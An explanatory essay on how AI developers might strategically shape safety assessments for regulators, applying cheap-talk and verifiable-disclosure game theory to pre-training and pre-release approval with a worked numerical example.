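# What AI developers tell regulators: strategic disclosure in safety assessments and pre-approval review

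## What the developer knows, what the regulator wants, and why they differ

A safety assessment is a developer's own report to a regulator on the risks of an AI model or a planned training run. Regulators ask for these assessments because they usually know less about the systems than the companies that build them. But the companies care how the regulator responds, and they can exaggerate, leave out results, choose tests that are likely to go well, or avoid tests that might go badly. Economists call this strategic disclosure and study it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide.

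Suppose a company plans to train a model larger than any it has built. Computers will spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to fit enormous amounts of text. Before the run starts, a regulator asks how dangerous the resulting model will be. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI in the United States, sets out what the company might have to file. Any run above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the elementary calculations a computer performs) would require an application. The company would have to fully specify the model and its training data, provide a timetable, forecast the model's performance at successive points in the run, and describe its safety measures and the security of its data centres. The regulator would examine the forecasts most closely, and if it could not verify the reasoning behind them, it would probably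 not let the run begin.

### Why the developer knows more

The developer holds most of the information that would answer the regulator's question. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what governments would need from developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. This includes the design, computing power, data and objectives of current and upcoming training runs, the results of internal safety tests, and near misses that never became public incidents. Developers also keep checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions of their earlier models, so they can see at what stage a given ability appeared. Outsiders see the finished product and whatever the company decides to publish. As a result, regulators have often been caught off guard, and the paper cites early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not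 address general-purpose foundation models.

Drug regulators see much more of a firm's testing than AI regulators do. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows clinical trials at roughly the same time as the firm, though less precisely. In the formal models of drug approval they review, the firm may start with a better guess about its product, but every experiment is public. By contrast, many AI developers hesitate to share information about their models and have reasons to limit it, and they may not document some of their internal testing. A model of AI reporting therefore has to allow for hidden test results, which the classic models of drug approval mostly do not.

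### Why it wants approval anyway

A developer that gets permission to release a model collects the revenue, but if the model then helps somebody build a weapon, the damage falls mostly on people with no connection to the company. Economists call such harm an externality, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) bases part of its case for government oversight on it. Competition makes the problem worse because the first firm to market expects an outsized reward. *Certified Safe* cites a July 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush testing to meet a launch date.

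A developer can act in good faith and believe in its product, yet still hold it to a lower standard than the public would, because the developer gets all of the gains but bears only part of the losses. Carpenter and Ezell make the same assumption about firms in general, that the regulator probably has a higher bar for launching a product than the firm does.

Other incentives bring the developer's interests closer to the regulator's. A company whose model caused a disaster could face lawsuits and lose customers. Drug firms also have a reason to keep the regulator's good opinion, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, because most of their profit comes from new products that the same agency has yet to approve. AI developers also release new models regularly, so they would presumably have some of the same incentive under a licensing regime. It is unclear how strong that incentive would be, and it would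 have to outweigh the gains from a launch that might be worth billions.

### An assessment made before training is a forecast

Before training there is no model to test, so whatever the developer reports about the model's dangers is partly a prediction, which even an honest developer may get wrong.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) reconstruct how developers' safety plans anticipate dangerous abilities. Evaluators list the ways a future model could cause harm, work out which lesser abilities, or precursors, should appear before the dangerous ones, and design tasks to detect these precursors. If a model can do the tasks, the developer stops until it has precautions in place. For example, a cautious developer might watch for competent ordinary programming as a sign that skilled sabotage of software is coming.

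The inference works only if the precursors appear before the dangerous ability and testers draw out everything the model can do. The gap in computing power between the precursor and the dangerous ability also has to be large enough for somebody to notice and stop. Evaluators have to keep track of everything that will make the next model better, including data and algorithms as well as computing power. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers could not rigorously justify several of these assumptions, and that there was no track record of accurate forecasts. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in 2023 called predicting a model's capabilities before training "a fun guessing game".

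*Certified Safe* is more optimistic. It argues that developers can give usable estimates, with margins of error, by using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past models that relate computing power and data to how well a model predicts text. But it concedes that this method may not catch abilities that appear suddenly. The two positions are therefore closer than they look, since average performance may be fairly predictable even if the arrival of one particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, is not. The regulator is asking about the particular ability. All this evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, and developers have trained several generations of models since, so their forecasts may have improved.

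*Certified Safe* also claims that applicants would have good reasons to forecast accurately. A developer that predicts too much capability has to pay for safety measures it does not need, and one that predicts too little risks a pause in training or closer scrutiny. This seems only half convincing. The expense of a high forecast is immediate and certain, while a low forecast has consequences only after the run has begun, and only if somebody compares the checkpoints with the application. A developer in a hurry would therefore tend to forecast too little capability. When the forecast proved wrong, the regulator would have trouble telling whether the developer had lied or guessed badly.

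### Three kinds of request

Regulators can put the same question with very different powers behind it.

When a regulator requests information, the developer answers and no action follows automatically. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required developers above a computing threshold to report on their training activities and on red-teaming (tests in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave), but they did not need permission to continue. Under Kolt and colleagues' scheme, the official who receives a report can consult experts, ask for more detail, request or run further tests, or recommend new standards. A developer may still want to look good, but no single decision depends on how it words its report.

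An approval gate is a point that the developer may not pass without the regulator's consent. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. The United States has had such a gate for drugs since 1938. In 1937, as *Certified Safe* recounts, a manufacturer sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous antifreeze chemical, and more than 100 people died. The firm's laboratory had cleared the product after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance.

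A regulator can require approval before a model is trained or before it is released. Before release, the model exists and the regulator can test it directly. But the developer has already spent the money to build it, over a hundred million dollars for the most capable models of 2024 according to *Certified Safe*. Since only the income is still to come, the developer should want approval even more. Some harms can also happen before release. Thieves can copy the weights, or the company can use the model internally without telling anyone. Barnett and Thiergart add that developers themselves now accept that some systems may be unsafe even to create. These risks make a strong case for requiring approval before training, but the regulator has the weakest evidence at that point because it has no model to test.

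Public discussion tends to blur approval to deploy advanced AI with permission to develop it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in September 2026 that would pause advanced development and then require federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the same bill as requiring a permit to work on advanced AI at all. Anthropic's draft bill would instead let the government stop a release that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Under that power, a developer could release a model unless the government intervened, rather than having to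 wait for approval.

### A running example

The numbers used here to compare ways of handling developers' reports are illustrative and are not based on any estimate of real risks. There seems to be no published model of exactly this game for AI training.

A developer asks a regulator to approve one training run. The run is either safe or dangerous, and the developer knows which. Game theorists call this private knowledge the developer's type. The regulator knows only that the run is safe with probability 0.7. The regulator gets 10 for approving a safe run, −40 for approving a dangerous one, and 0 for refusing. The developer gets 100 from approval, whatever its type, and 0 from refusal.

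The two sets of payoffs are on different scales, so adding them to get 60 for a dangerous run doesn't measure what that run is worth to the world. For now, the 100 means only that every developer wants approval. Its size will matter once a fine or fee has to outweigh it.

The regulator can make two mistakes. A false approval lets a dangerous run go ahead and costs 40. A false refusal stops a safe run and forgoes the 10 it would have brought. One false approval is therefore as bad as four false refusals, and the approval rule follows from that ratio. Let *p* be the probability of safety that the regulator has in mind after reading whatever it has read. Approval is worth, on average,

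10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40.

Refusal is worth 0, so the regulator should approve only if 50*p* is greater than 40, which means *p* must exceed 0.8. A regulator that has learned nothing about the particular run puts *p* at 0.7, so it refuses.

Four simple policies serve as benchmarks:

| Policy | Average payoff per application | False approvals per 100 | False refusals per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
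| Refuse every run | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Approve every run | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 | 30 | 0 |
| Full information: approve exactly the safe runs | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Full review of every application, at a cost of 3 each | 7 − 3 = 4 | 0 | 0 |

A full review is the regulator's own examination of an application. In the example, it always reaches the right answer, so it produces the same decisions as full information, but it costs 3 per application, which leaves a gain of 4. If a review cost more than 7, the regulator would do better to refuse every application. Where the regulator has the staff to review everything, a scheme that relies on developers' reports is worth adopting only if it yields more than 4. No scheme can yield more than 7, as long as the regulator does not count fees and fines as a gain.

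The first row also shows that safe developers lose out when the regulator cannot identify them. Seventy of every hundred developers have safe runs, but they lose 100 each because the regulator cannot distinguish them from the other thirty, so they have a strong reason to want the regulator to believe them.

### How much depends on the simplifications

The payoffs matter most. Suppose a dangerous run did harm of 20 instead of 40. The threshold would drop to 20/30, or about 0.67, and an uninformed regulator would approve every application and gain 1 per application on average. It would switch to refusing them all if the harm rose above about 23. If the harm were 400, the regulator would want to be almost 98 percent sure that a run was safe before approving it.

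Real AI regulators would have to choose such numbers with very little evidence. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug regulators know the common ways drugs go wrong, such as liver damage, and have long records from which to estimate the odds. For frontier AI, it is unclear whether anybody can list all the harms, let alone estimate their probabilities, so two sensible regulators could easily end up on opposite sides of 23.

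For a gate before training, the assumption that the developer knows its type is almost as important. Suppose instead that it makes a forecast, reports it honestly, and is right 90 percent of the time whether the run is safe or dangerous. Out of 100 runs, the regulator would receive favourable forecasts for 63 safe ones and 3 dangerous ones. Approving those 66 brings in 630 − 120 = 510, or 5.1 per application. Nobody has lied, and the best attainable result has still fallen from 7 to 5.1. At 80 percent accuracy it falls to 3.2. At 60 percent, a favourable forecast raises the probability of safety only to about 0.78, which is below the threshold, so the regulator should refuse even a developer it trusts completely. (A full review that is always right is equally unrealistic before training, for the same reason.)

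Because the example has only two types, the decision is yes or no. Actual risks vary in degree and kind, and a model might be harmless in biology but dangerous in computer security. Regulators could also attach conditions, which the example doesn't allow. Anderljung and colleagues expect that deployment with added safeguards will often be the right answer.

Finally, the example has one developer applying once, so it leaves out competition and repeat applications, which would have opposing effects. Rivals would pressure the developer to apply early with thin evidence, though they would also give the regulator something to compare its application with. A developer that expected to apply again next year would have a reputation to protect.

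### What equilibrium means

In the benchmarks, the regulator either reads nothing or somehow learns the truth. Game theorists study what happens when it reads reports from interested parties by looking for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that nobody has a reason to depart from. In equilibrium, the regulator draws correct inferences from each report, taking into account which developers would send it, and then makes its best decision. Each type of developer anticipates how the regulator will read each possible report and sends the one that serves it best. Equilibrium describes behaviour after the regulator has learned how far to trust reports, so a new agency might well believe too much for a while.

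The following pattern fails the test. Suppose that reports are plain statements, which cost nothing to make and which the regulator cannot check. All the safe developers report that their runs are safe. Half of the dangerous ones admit the danger, and the other half claim to be safe. The regulator then receives 85 claims of safety from 100 applications, and 70 of those claims are true. Each claim has a probability of 70/85, or about 0.82, of being true, so the regulator is right to approve all 85, and its part of the pattern passes the test.

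The 15 developers who admitted the danger have an incentive to claim to be safe instead, because the regulator refuses them and they get nothing, whereas that claim would have brought them 100. Once they change their reports, all 100 applicants claim to be safe, the probability that a claim is true returns to 0.7, and the regulator should stop approving.

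## When a developer's unverified word tells the regulator anything

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make and nobody can check it. "This run is safe" is cheap talk when a developer writes it on an application form. In the running example, it carried no information because the dangerous developers copied the safe ones. A longer form or a scale from 1 to 10 wouldn't help, because the dangerous developers could copy those answers too.

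To see why, suppose a system of unverified reports is in equilibrium. Each type of developer, safe or dangerous, can file exactly what the other would have filed, and so get at least the other's chance of approval. Both types care only about approval, so they must have the same chance of it, *q*. Out of 100 applications, the 70 safe runs then add 700*q* to the regulator's payoff and the 30 dangerous ones subtract 1,200*q*, for an average of −5*q* per application. The regulator can always get 0 by refusing everyone, so *q* cannot be above zero in equilibrium. It therefore refuses every application and gets 0, instead of the average of 7 per application it would get with full information.

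*Signaling Games*, a survey by Sobel (2007), calls this a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's message is unrelated to what it knows and the receiver ignores it. Every cheap-talk game has one, even when both parties want the same thing, because a sender has no reason to choose its words carefully if the receiver will ignore them. The running example has no other kind of equilibrium. Sobel explains that talk can convey information only if different types of sender want different decisions, and here safe and dangerous developers both want approval.

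Babbling can also lead to approval. If 90 runs in 100 were safe, the regulator would approve them all and gain 5 per application on average, but it would learn no more from developers than when it refuses them all.

### When the developer has something to lose

Now suppose the developer itself would lose 120 from a dangerous run, through lawsuits, lost customers or harm to its own people. A developer with a dangerous run would get 100 − 120 = −20 from approval and 0 from refusal, so it admits the danger. A developer with a safe run still wants approval and says the run is safe. The regulator can believe both, and it earns the full 7 per application without checking anything.

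If the private loss is only 60, a dangerous developer still gains 40 from approval, so it claims to be safe and the regulator's payoff returns to 0. A developer's claim is informative only if its private loss exceeds 100, the value of approval, so the regulator needs to know whether applicants would lose more or less than that. If it trusts them because it thinks they would lose 120, but they would lose only 60, it approves everyone and loses 5 per application.

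Liability law can raise the private loss only to a limit, because courts cannot collect more than a company owns. The 120 is an average loss. If a dangerous run leads to disaster one time in ten, the disaster has to cost the developer 1,200 to produce that average. A developer worth 800 can lose at most 80 on average, so it would lie however strict the law was. Insurance would shrink the loss further unless the insurer charged more for dangerous runs. A developer also partly chooses its exposure. Antić and Persico, in *Cheap Talk with Endogenous Conflict of Interest*, analyse cases in which the parties settle how far their interests diverge before they communicate, for instance when investors buy shares in an enterprise. So a regulator may learn something about how far to trust an assessment by looking at who owns the company and who would pay its damages.

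Reputation works in a similar way for a developer that expects to apply again. One future approval of the same size isn't enough to keep it honest, because that approval is worth less than 100 today and the developer loses it only if somebody discovers the lie. Reputation can keep the developer honest only if it expects to make several more applications and the danger comes to light before it makes them.

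A common argument for trusting developers is that they share the public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe, because it would harm their owners and staff too. This has some force for harms that large, but competition can undermine it. Suppose the developer suffers 30 of the 120 only if it caused the disaster, and the other 90 whoever caused it. If the regulator refuses the run, a rival (perhaps in another country) goes ahead with an equally dangerous one with probability *r*. Refusal is now worth −90*r* to the developer instead of 0, while approval is still worth −20. Once *r* is above 20/90, or about 0.22, the developer prefers approval and might even think of its own run as the lesser evil. It will then lie to get approval, so its word is worthless to the regulator.

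The argument also doesn't cover harms that fall only on outsiders. Even a developer that sincerely fears catastrophe can report only what it believes, and the companies that apply to train the largest models are presumably the ones that think the risk is low.

Developers will differ in how much they stand to lose. Suppose half of the dangerous ones would lose 120 and the other half 60. The first half admit the danger and the second half claim to be safe. This pattern was unstable when every developer wanted approval, but it is stable now because the developers that admit the danger would be worse off if they were approved. Of every 100 applications, the regulator approves the 85 that claim to be safe and earns an average of (700 − 600)/100 = 1 per application. That is better than 0, but 15 dangerous runs go ahead. A fine for false statements would add to what a lying developer loses. *Strategic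 Communication with Lying Costs* covers this middle ground between lying without penalty and being unable to lie.

### When the question is how much

Regulators often decide how much to allow rather than whether to allow anything. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied decisions of this kind, and most later work on cheap talk starts from their model.

Let *t* be the safety of a planned run, a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants to permit a scale of *t*, so that safer runs can be bigger. The developer knows *t* and wants a scale of *t* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the scale the regulator permits and the scale that side wants.

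With a bias of 0.1, a developer with *t* = 0.3 would report 0.4 if the regulator believed exact reports. The regulator would start subtracting 0.1, the developer would add another 0.1 to compensate, and the regulator would soon learn nothing from the reports.

Cruder reports can survive. Suppose that the developer says only "low", meaning that *t* is below some point *a*, or "high", meaning that it is above. The regulator's best answer is the middle of the range, which is *a*/2 after "low" and (1 + *a*)/2 after "high". For the developer to use the words honestly, it must be indifferent between the two answers when *t* is exactly *a*. The scale it wants at that point, *a* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between them:

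*a* + *b* = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2] = *a*/2 + 1/4, so *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the split between "low" and "high" reports comes at 0.3, and the regulator answers "low" with 0.15 and "high" with 0.65. A developer at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both answers. A developer at 0.2 wants 0.3 and would exaggerate a little if it could, but its only other option is to say "high". That would get it 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so it says "low".

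A regulator that ignored the developer would permit 0.5 every time, with an expected squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. The two reports reduce that to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The developer also gains from being believed, because its expected loss is the regulator's error plus *b*². That loss is about 0.041 with the two reports, and would be 0.01 if the developer could prove *t* exactly.

A third report is impossible at this level of bias. Under the same indifference condition, each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it, so three ranges would have lengths of *x*, *x* + 0.4 and *x* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1. With a bias of 0.01, up to seven reports are possible. With a bias of 0.25, the split falls to 0, the "low" range disappears, and the regulator learns nothing from what the developer says.

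Crawford and Sobel proved, under fairly general assumptions, that equilibrium reports give an interval rather than a number. They also showed, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they use the equilibrium with the most intervals. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that these equilibria exist and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands. Because reports give only intervals, an AI regulator that asks for the probability of a disaster to two decimal places may learn no more than if it had asked for "low" or "high".

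The model doesn't fit permits well, though, because it relies on the developer being afraid of getting too much, and a permit normally sets only a maximum. A developer that wanted 0.3 could accept permission for 0.65 and use less than half of it, so every developer would say "high". With a bias this small, the regulator would do better to ignore reports and set a ceiling of 0.9 for everyone. Developers below 0.8 would then choose *t* + 0.1 and the rest would choose 0.9, for an expected squared error of about 0.009. This works only because these developers don't always want the largest run they can get. A developer that did would choose 0.9 whatever its *t*.

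### Developers that always want more

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study senders who want the same thing whatever the facts are, such as a salesperson on commission. Such a sender always chooses the message with the best result for them, so every message they actually use must be worth the same to them. They can therefore convey information only if the receiver has different responses that the sender values equally.

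In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms and prefers one of them. A developer with two designs for its next model, A and B, is in a similar position. In this version, one design is safe and the other is dangerous, each is equally likely to be the safe one, and the regulator will approve at most one. The developer gains 100 if A is approved and 200 if B is. The regulator has the same payoffs as in the running example, so it must be at least 80 percent sure that a design is safe before approving it. Without advice, it refuses both.

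If the regulator always followed the developer's recommendation, the developer would recommend B every time. Suppose instead that the developer recommends B whenever B is safe and also in a quarter of the cases where A is safe. Then a recommendation of B is right with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. At that probability the regulator does equally well whether or not it approves B, so suppose it approves B half the time. A recommendation of B is then worth 100 to the developer. So is a recommendation of A, which is always true and which the regulator always follows. Neither side has a reason to change. The regulator earns 3.75 on average, all of it from the cases in which the developer recommends A.

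The developer becomes credible by making its favourite recommendation less reliable. Lipnowski and Ravid turn this into a general test. Suppose the sender wants a payoff higher than it would get by saying nothing. It can get that payoff with cheap talk exactly when some way of informing the receiver, honest or not, gives the sender at least that much even after its least favourable message. In the example, telling the whole truth would give the developer 100 or 200, depending on which design was safe. No other scheme has a better worst case, so the most it can get is 100.

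The test fails when there is only one design to approve. Any scheme that sometimes convinces the regulator must at other times leave it more doubtful than before, and the developer then gets 0. Lipnowski and Ravid find that with only one proposal, as in the running example, neither side can do better than if the sender said nothing. But their result applies to a single encounter. They cite a theorem by Margaria and Smolin (2018) showing that far more is possible when long-lived parties deal with each other repeatedly, because the receiver can respond to what the sender said in the past.

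This suggests that a regulator will learn more from comparisons than from verdicts. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008), in *Clearly Biased Experts*, argue that an expert whose bias is obvious to everyone can still make credible comparisons across several dimensions, for example that one product is better than another. This works only if the developer doesn't care too much which way the comparison comes out, which rules out some tempting questions. For example, a regulator with one team of inspectors might ask the developer whether they should look at biological risks or computer security. The developer would send them wherever they would find nothing, which is a problem for any questionnaire meant to steer a first stage of review.

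### A second round of talk

More conversation doesn't help when the regulator has one applicant and can only approve or reject. A dangerous developer can answer every question the regulator asks as a safe one would, so both types still have the same chance of approval, and the argument from the start of this section still applies.

Further rounds of communication can help when decisions are graded. Sobel notes that they enlarge the set of possible equilibria, and he credits Aumann and Hart (2003) and Forges. In *The art of conversation*, Krishna and Morgan (2004) study how a decision maker can draw information out of an expert in several stages. With a bias of 0.1, a conversation in stages could go as follows.

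The developer first says whether *t* is below 0.2. If it is, the regulator permits 0.1. If not, they hold a lottery that neither can rig. Each picks a number from 1 to 9 at the same moment, and the remainder when their sum is divided by 9 decides what happens next. With probability 5/9, the developer says whether *t* is above 0.4, and the regulator permits 0.7 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't. With probability 4/9, the conversation stops and the regulator permits 0.6.

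The lottery keeps the developer's first answer honest. A developer at exactly 0.2 wants a scale of 0.3. If it says "below", it gets 0.1, a squared loss of 0.04. If it says "above", it has a 5/9 chance of getting 0.3, with no loss, and a 4/9 chance of getting 0.6, with a squared loss of 0.09, so its expected loss is also 0.04. It therefore has no reason to lie, and developers just below 0.2 strictly prefer to tell the truth.

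This procedure reduces the regulator's expected error only slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The regulator also has to accept the lottery's result. When the conversation stops, it would want to ask another question, but if developers expected that, they would no longer fear the 0.6 and their first answer would stop being reliable.

*Noisy talk* reaches a similar conclusion about chance. In the version of the model used here, small random errors in transmission can make communication more useful for almost any bias. *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* instead has the receiver choose a series of tests, and the sender sees each result privately and reports it. With the right sequence, the sender stays truthful at every step and the receiver can learn the truth very precisely over part of the range. This requires that the sender know only what it has learned from the tests so far. But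 an AI developer can run its own tests whenever it likes, and probably will have done so before the regulator chooses the first one.

### A second informant

The regulator could also consult a second expert. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds one to Crawford and Sobel's model. Both experts know *t*, they speak publicly one after the other, and each has its own bias. If both are biased in the same direction, the regulator gains nothing from consulting both and should listen only to the less biased one. Adding the other can even make the decision worse. In one equilibrium, with biases of 1/40 and 1/9, the decision maker's expected error is about 0.025, while consulting only the less biased expert could have reduced it to 0.008.

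Outside evaluators who depend on developers for contracts probably lean the same way as their clients, only less. Suppose that the developer's bias is 0.1 and the evaluator's is 0.02. The evaluator alone can support five distinct reports, and the regulator's expected error is about 0.0065, compared with 0.031 with the developer alone. In Krishna and Morgan's model, the developer's assessment then adds nothing to the evaluator's. But that model assumes that both experts know everything, whereas an evaluator usually sees only what the developer chooses to show it. Ignoring the more biased expert is also not the right policy in every model. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a second expert can help even if it is as biased as the first or more so, and that the decision maker prefers experts who lean the same way.

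In Krishna and Morgan's model, two experts are more useful when they are biased in opposite directions. Consulting both is then always better than consulting one, unless both are so extreme that neither can be believed about anything. The published version of *A model of expertise* (2001) adds that a longer debate, with a chance for rebuttal, may reveal the whole truth.

The regulator can learn more when it has several things to decide. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that two or more informants can then reveal everything in all but special cases, however strongly they disagree with the decision maker. For example, a regulator might have to set both the scale of a training run and the security around it. The developer wants too large a scale but agrees with the regulator about security, while a security contractor wants to sell too much protection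 but doesn't care about scale. The regulator can ask the developer how much security the run needs and the contractor how large it can safely be. Real informants will be biased on both matters, but each may still agree with the regulator on some combination of the two, and the regulator should ask it about that combination. This works only if the informants all know the facts and have biases in different directions. The regulator must also be able to set conditions, because a plain yes or no leaves only one thing to decide.

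A rival developer has the expertise and the motive to expose a competitor, but its testimony doesn't help the regulator if it wants the application refused whatever the facts are. Such a rival is as extreme as the applicant. The two would fight over the decision in the same way whether the run was safe or dangerous, so the chance of approval would again be the same for both types, and the regulator would again refuse everyone.

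Employees look more promising, because what they want may depend on the facts. An engineer whose pay rises a little after a launch, and who would dread having helped cause a disaster, wants safe runs approved and dangerous ones refused. The regulator could believe this engineer without hearing from the company, and would earn the full 7. This is the same test the company faced at 100, with much smaller sums on both sides. A large shareholding or the prospect of being fired for speaking up could outweigh that dread.

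## Evidence that can be checked but also withheld

A developer may be able to support its claims with evidence, such as test results that the regulator can reproduce. Economists call disclosure verifiable when a firm can withhold its evidence but can't fake it. Suppose that every developer in the running example holds proof of its type. The 70 safe developers in every 100 show theirs, because approval is worth 100 to them. The dangerous ones can't do the same because they have no proof of safety. The regulator concludes that the 30 silent developers are dangerous, refuses them, and earns the full 7 per application without reviewing anybody.

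### Why silence counts as bad news

With more than two types, the same reasoning applies to each level in turn, starting from the top, in a process economists call unravelling. Suppose that runs have safety levels from 1 to 5, all equally common, and that the regulator permits a scale in proportion to the level it expects. If nobody showed any evidence, the regulator would expect level 3, so developers at levels 4 and 5 would do better by showing theirs. Only developers at levels 1 to 3 would then stay silent, and the regulator would expect level 2 from them. Developers at level 3 would now gain by showing their evidence, which would lower the expectation for the rest to 1.5, and then those at level 2 would gain by showing theirs. Only developers at level 1 would stay silent, so the regulator could infer their level from their silence.

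Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100, and the seller may label it vaguely but not falsely. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should expect an empty box. Grossman chose a hard case, a monopolist who will never meet the customer again and has no reputation to protect.

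Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, and gave a regulated firm facing its regulator as one example. In his main model, a salesman holds several pieces of data and may conceal any of them. In one equilibrium, the buyer ignores everything the salesman says, as in cheap talk. Milgrom sets this equilibrium aside as unnatural, because a buyer who sees proof that bears on the purchase has no good reason to disregard it.

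The argument has three premises: the developer can't fake the evidence, showing it costs nothing, and the regulator knows that the developer has it. Milgrom acknowledges that the last is a strong assumption. In effect, he assumes that the buyer (here, the regulator) can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

### Evidence that is doubtful or costly to show

A genuine test result may not apply to the model that customers are using. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documentation and ordinary customer access were generally not enough to confirm that a provider was serving the model it had evaluated. Outsiders then have only the company's word that the result applies, and to that extent they can't check the evidence. A regulator with legal powers could ask to run the test itself, but not before the model is trained, when only a forecast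 is available.

The second premise fails if disclosure gives away something valuable. Robert Verrecchia modelled this case in 1983 and predicted that firms disclose less when disclosure costs them more, according to *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026). The same paper finds that competition, one source of such costs, can raise or lower disclosure when readers process information imperfectly.

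Long (2023), in *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem*, gives a simple version with used cars. A car's quality is anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a certificate that proves it costs *c*. Let *v* be the price of an uncertified car. A seller buys the certificate if the car's quality minus *c* is at least *v*, so uncertified cars range in quality from 0 to *v* + *c*. Buyers pay the average quality of these cars, (*v* + *c*)/2, so *v* = *c*, and only cars with quality above 2*c* get certificates. If the fee is 0.1, sellers of the worst fifth of cars don't buy certificates, and if it is above 0.5, no seller does.

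Small disclosure costs matter less in pre-approval review. A safe developer will pay up to 100 to prove it is safe, so a fee of 5 deters nobody. But suppose that a fifth of the safe developers could prove safety only by revealing a training method, and that this would cost them 150 in lost business. These 14 developers would rather be refused, so they would stay silent along with the 30 dangerous ones. The regulator would refuse them all, and its payoff would fall from 7 to 5.6.

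### Developers that may have nothing to show

Milgrom suggested studying a case where the buyer can't verify how much data a salesman has, but he didn't analyze it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied a version of it to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release wouldn't harm the firm's future earnings. In his set-up, as restated in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the manager may have no evidence, and a manager with bad evidence can pretend to have none. Unravelling fails because a manager who has no evidence can't prove it.

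In the running example, suppose a developer of either type has conclusive evidence of its type with probability 0.6. The developer still knows its type but may be unable to prove it.

| Of 100 applications | Has evidence | Has none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 42 show it | 28 stay silent |
| Dangerous | 18 claim to have none | 12 stay silent |

Of the 58 silent developers, 28 are safe, so a silent developer is safe with probability 28/58, or about 0.48. Because this is below the threshold of 0.8, the regulator refuses all 58. It approves no unsafe developers, but the 28 safe developers without evidence told the truth and still lose 100 each. The 42 approvals earn the regulator 4.2 per application, barely more than the 4 it would get by reviewing every application in full. If fewer than about 57 percent of developers had evidence, full review would be the better policy.

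Concealment does a different kind of harm in a safer population. Suppose that 90 runs in 100 are safe and that half of all developers hold evidence. Even if every safe developer with evidence shows it, 45 safe developers and 10 dangerous ones stay silent. The probability of safety after silence is then 0.82, so the regulator approves. Ten dangerous runs go ahead, five of them by developers who hold proof of the danger, and the regulator's payoff is 5. Safe developers don't need to show their evidence, since they would be approved anyway. So unravelling also depends on developers getting better treatment for better evidence, which a yes-or-no decision doesn't always provide.

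### What a formal request adds

If all the premises held, a formal request would add nothing, because developers would already have shown everything that mattered. Grossman drew this conclusion about disclosure laws but advised treating it with extreme caution, because his theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

When a regulator doesn't know what evidence a developer has, asking for it at least shows whether the developer will answer. A company that has never published a result on biological weapons may not have run the test, may have thought the result unimportant, or may be hiding it. Once the regulator asks whether the company ran the test and what it found, the company is refusing to answer if it leaves the response blank, and if it falsely says no, somebody may later expose the lie.

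A regulator can also order developers to hand over whatever evidence they have. If they all obey, this helps in the safer population, where the regulator catches five of the ten dangerous runs and its payoff rises from 5 to 7. In the running example it gains nothing. The 18 dangerous developers with evidence have to admit the danger, but 28 safe and 12 dangerous developers stay silent. The probability that a silent developer is safe is therefore 0.7, and the regulator still refuses them.

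In the running example, a requirement to have conclusive evidence would raise the payoff from 4.2 to 7 if all 100 developers could meet it. But the 28 safe developers without evidence already have a strong reason to get it, because it would be worth 100 to them. They probably lack it because nobody has devised a conclusive test, and requiring evidence would not change that.

The wording of the request matters too. Grossman observes that a buyer who cares about a few specific facts can ask for them. Laws that require sellers to disclose everything important seem most useful when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. But a seller who fears being sued for leaving something out may disclose so much, much of it irrelevant, that the reader struggles to find what matters. Milgrom studied a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts, and found an equilibrium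 in which the seller reports the most favourable ones. A regulator with a small staff can prevent this by naming the results it wants to see, though the developer may still have chosen which tests to run.

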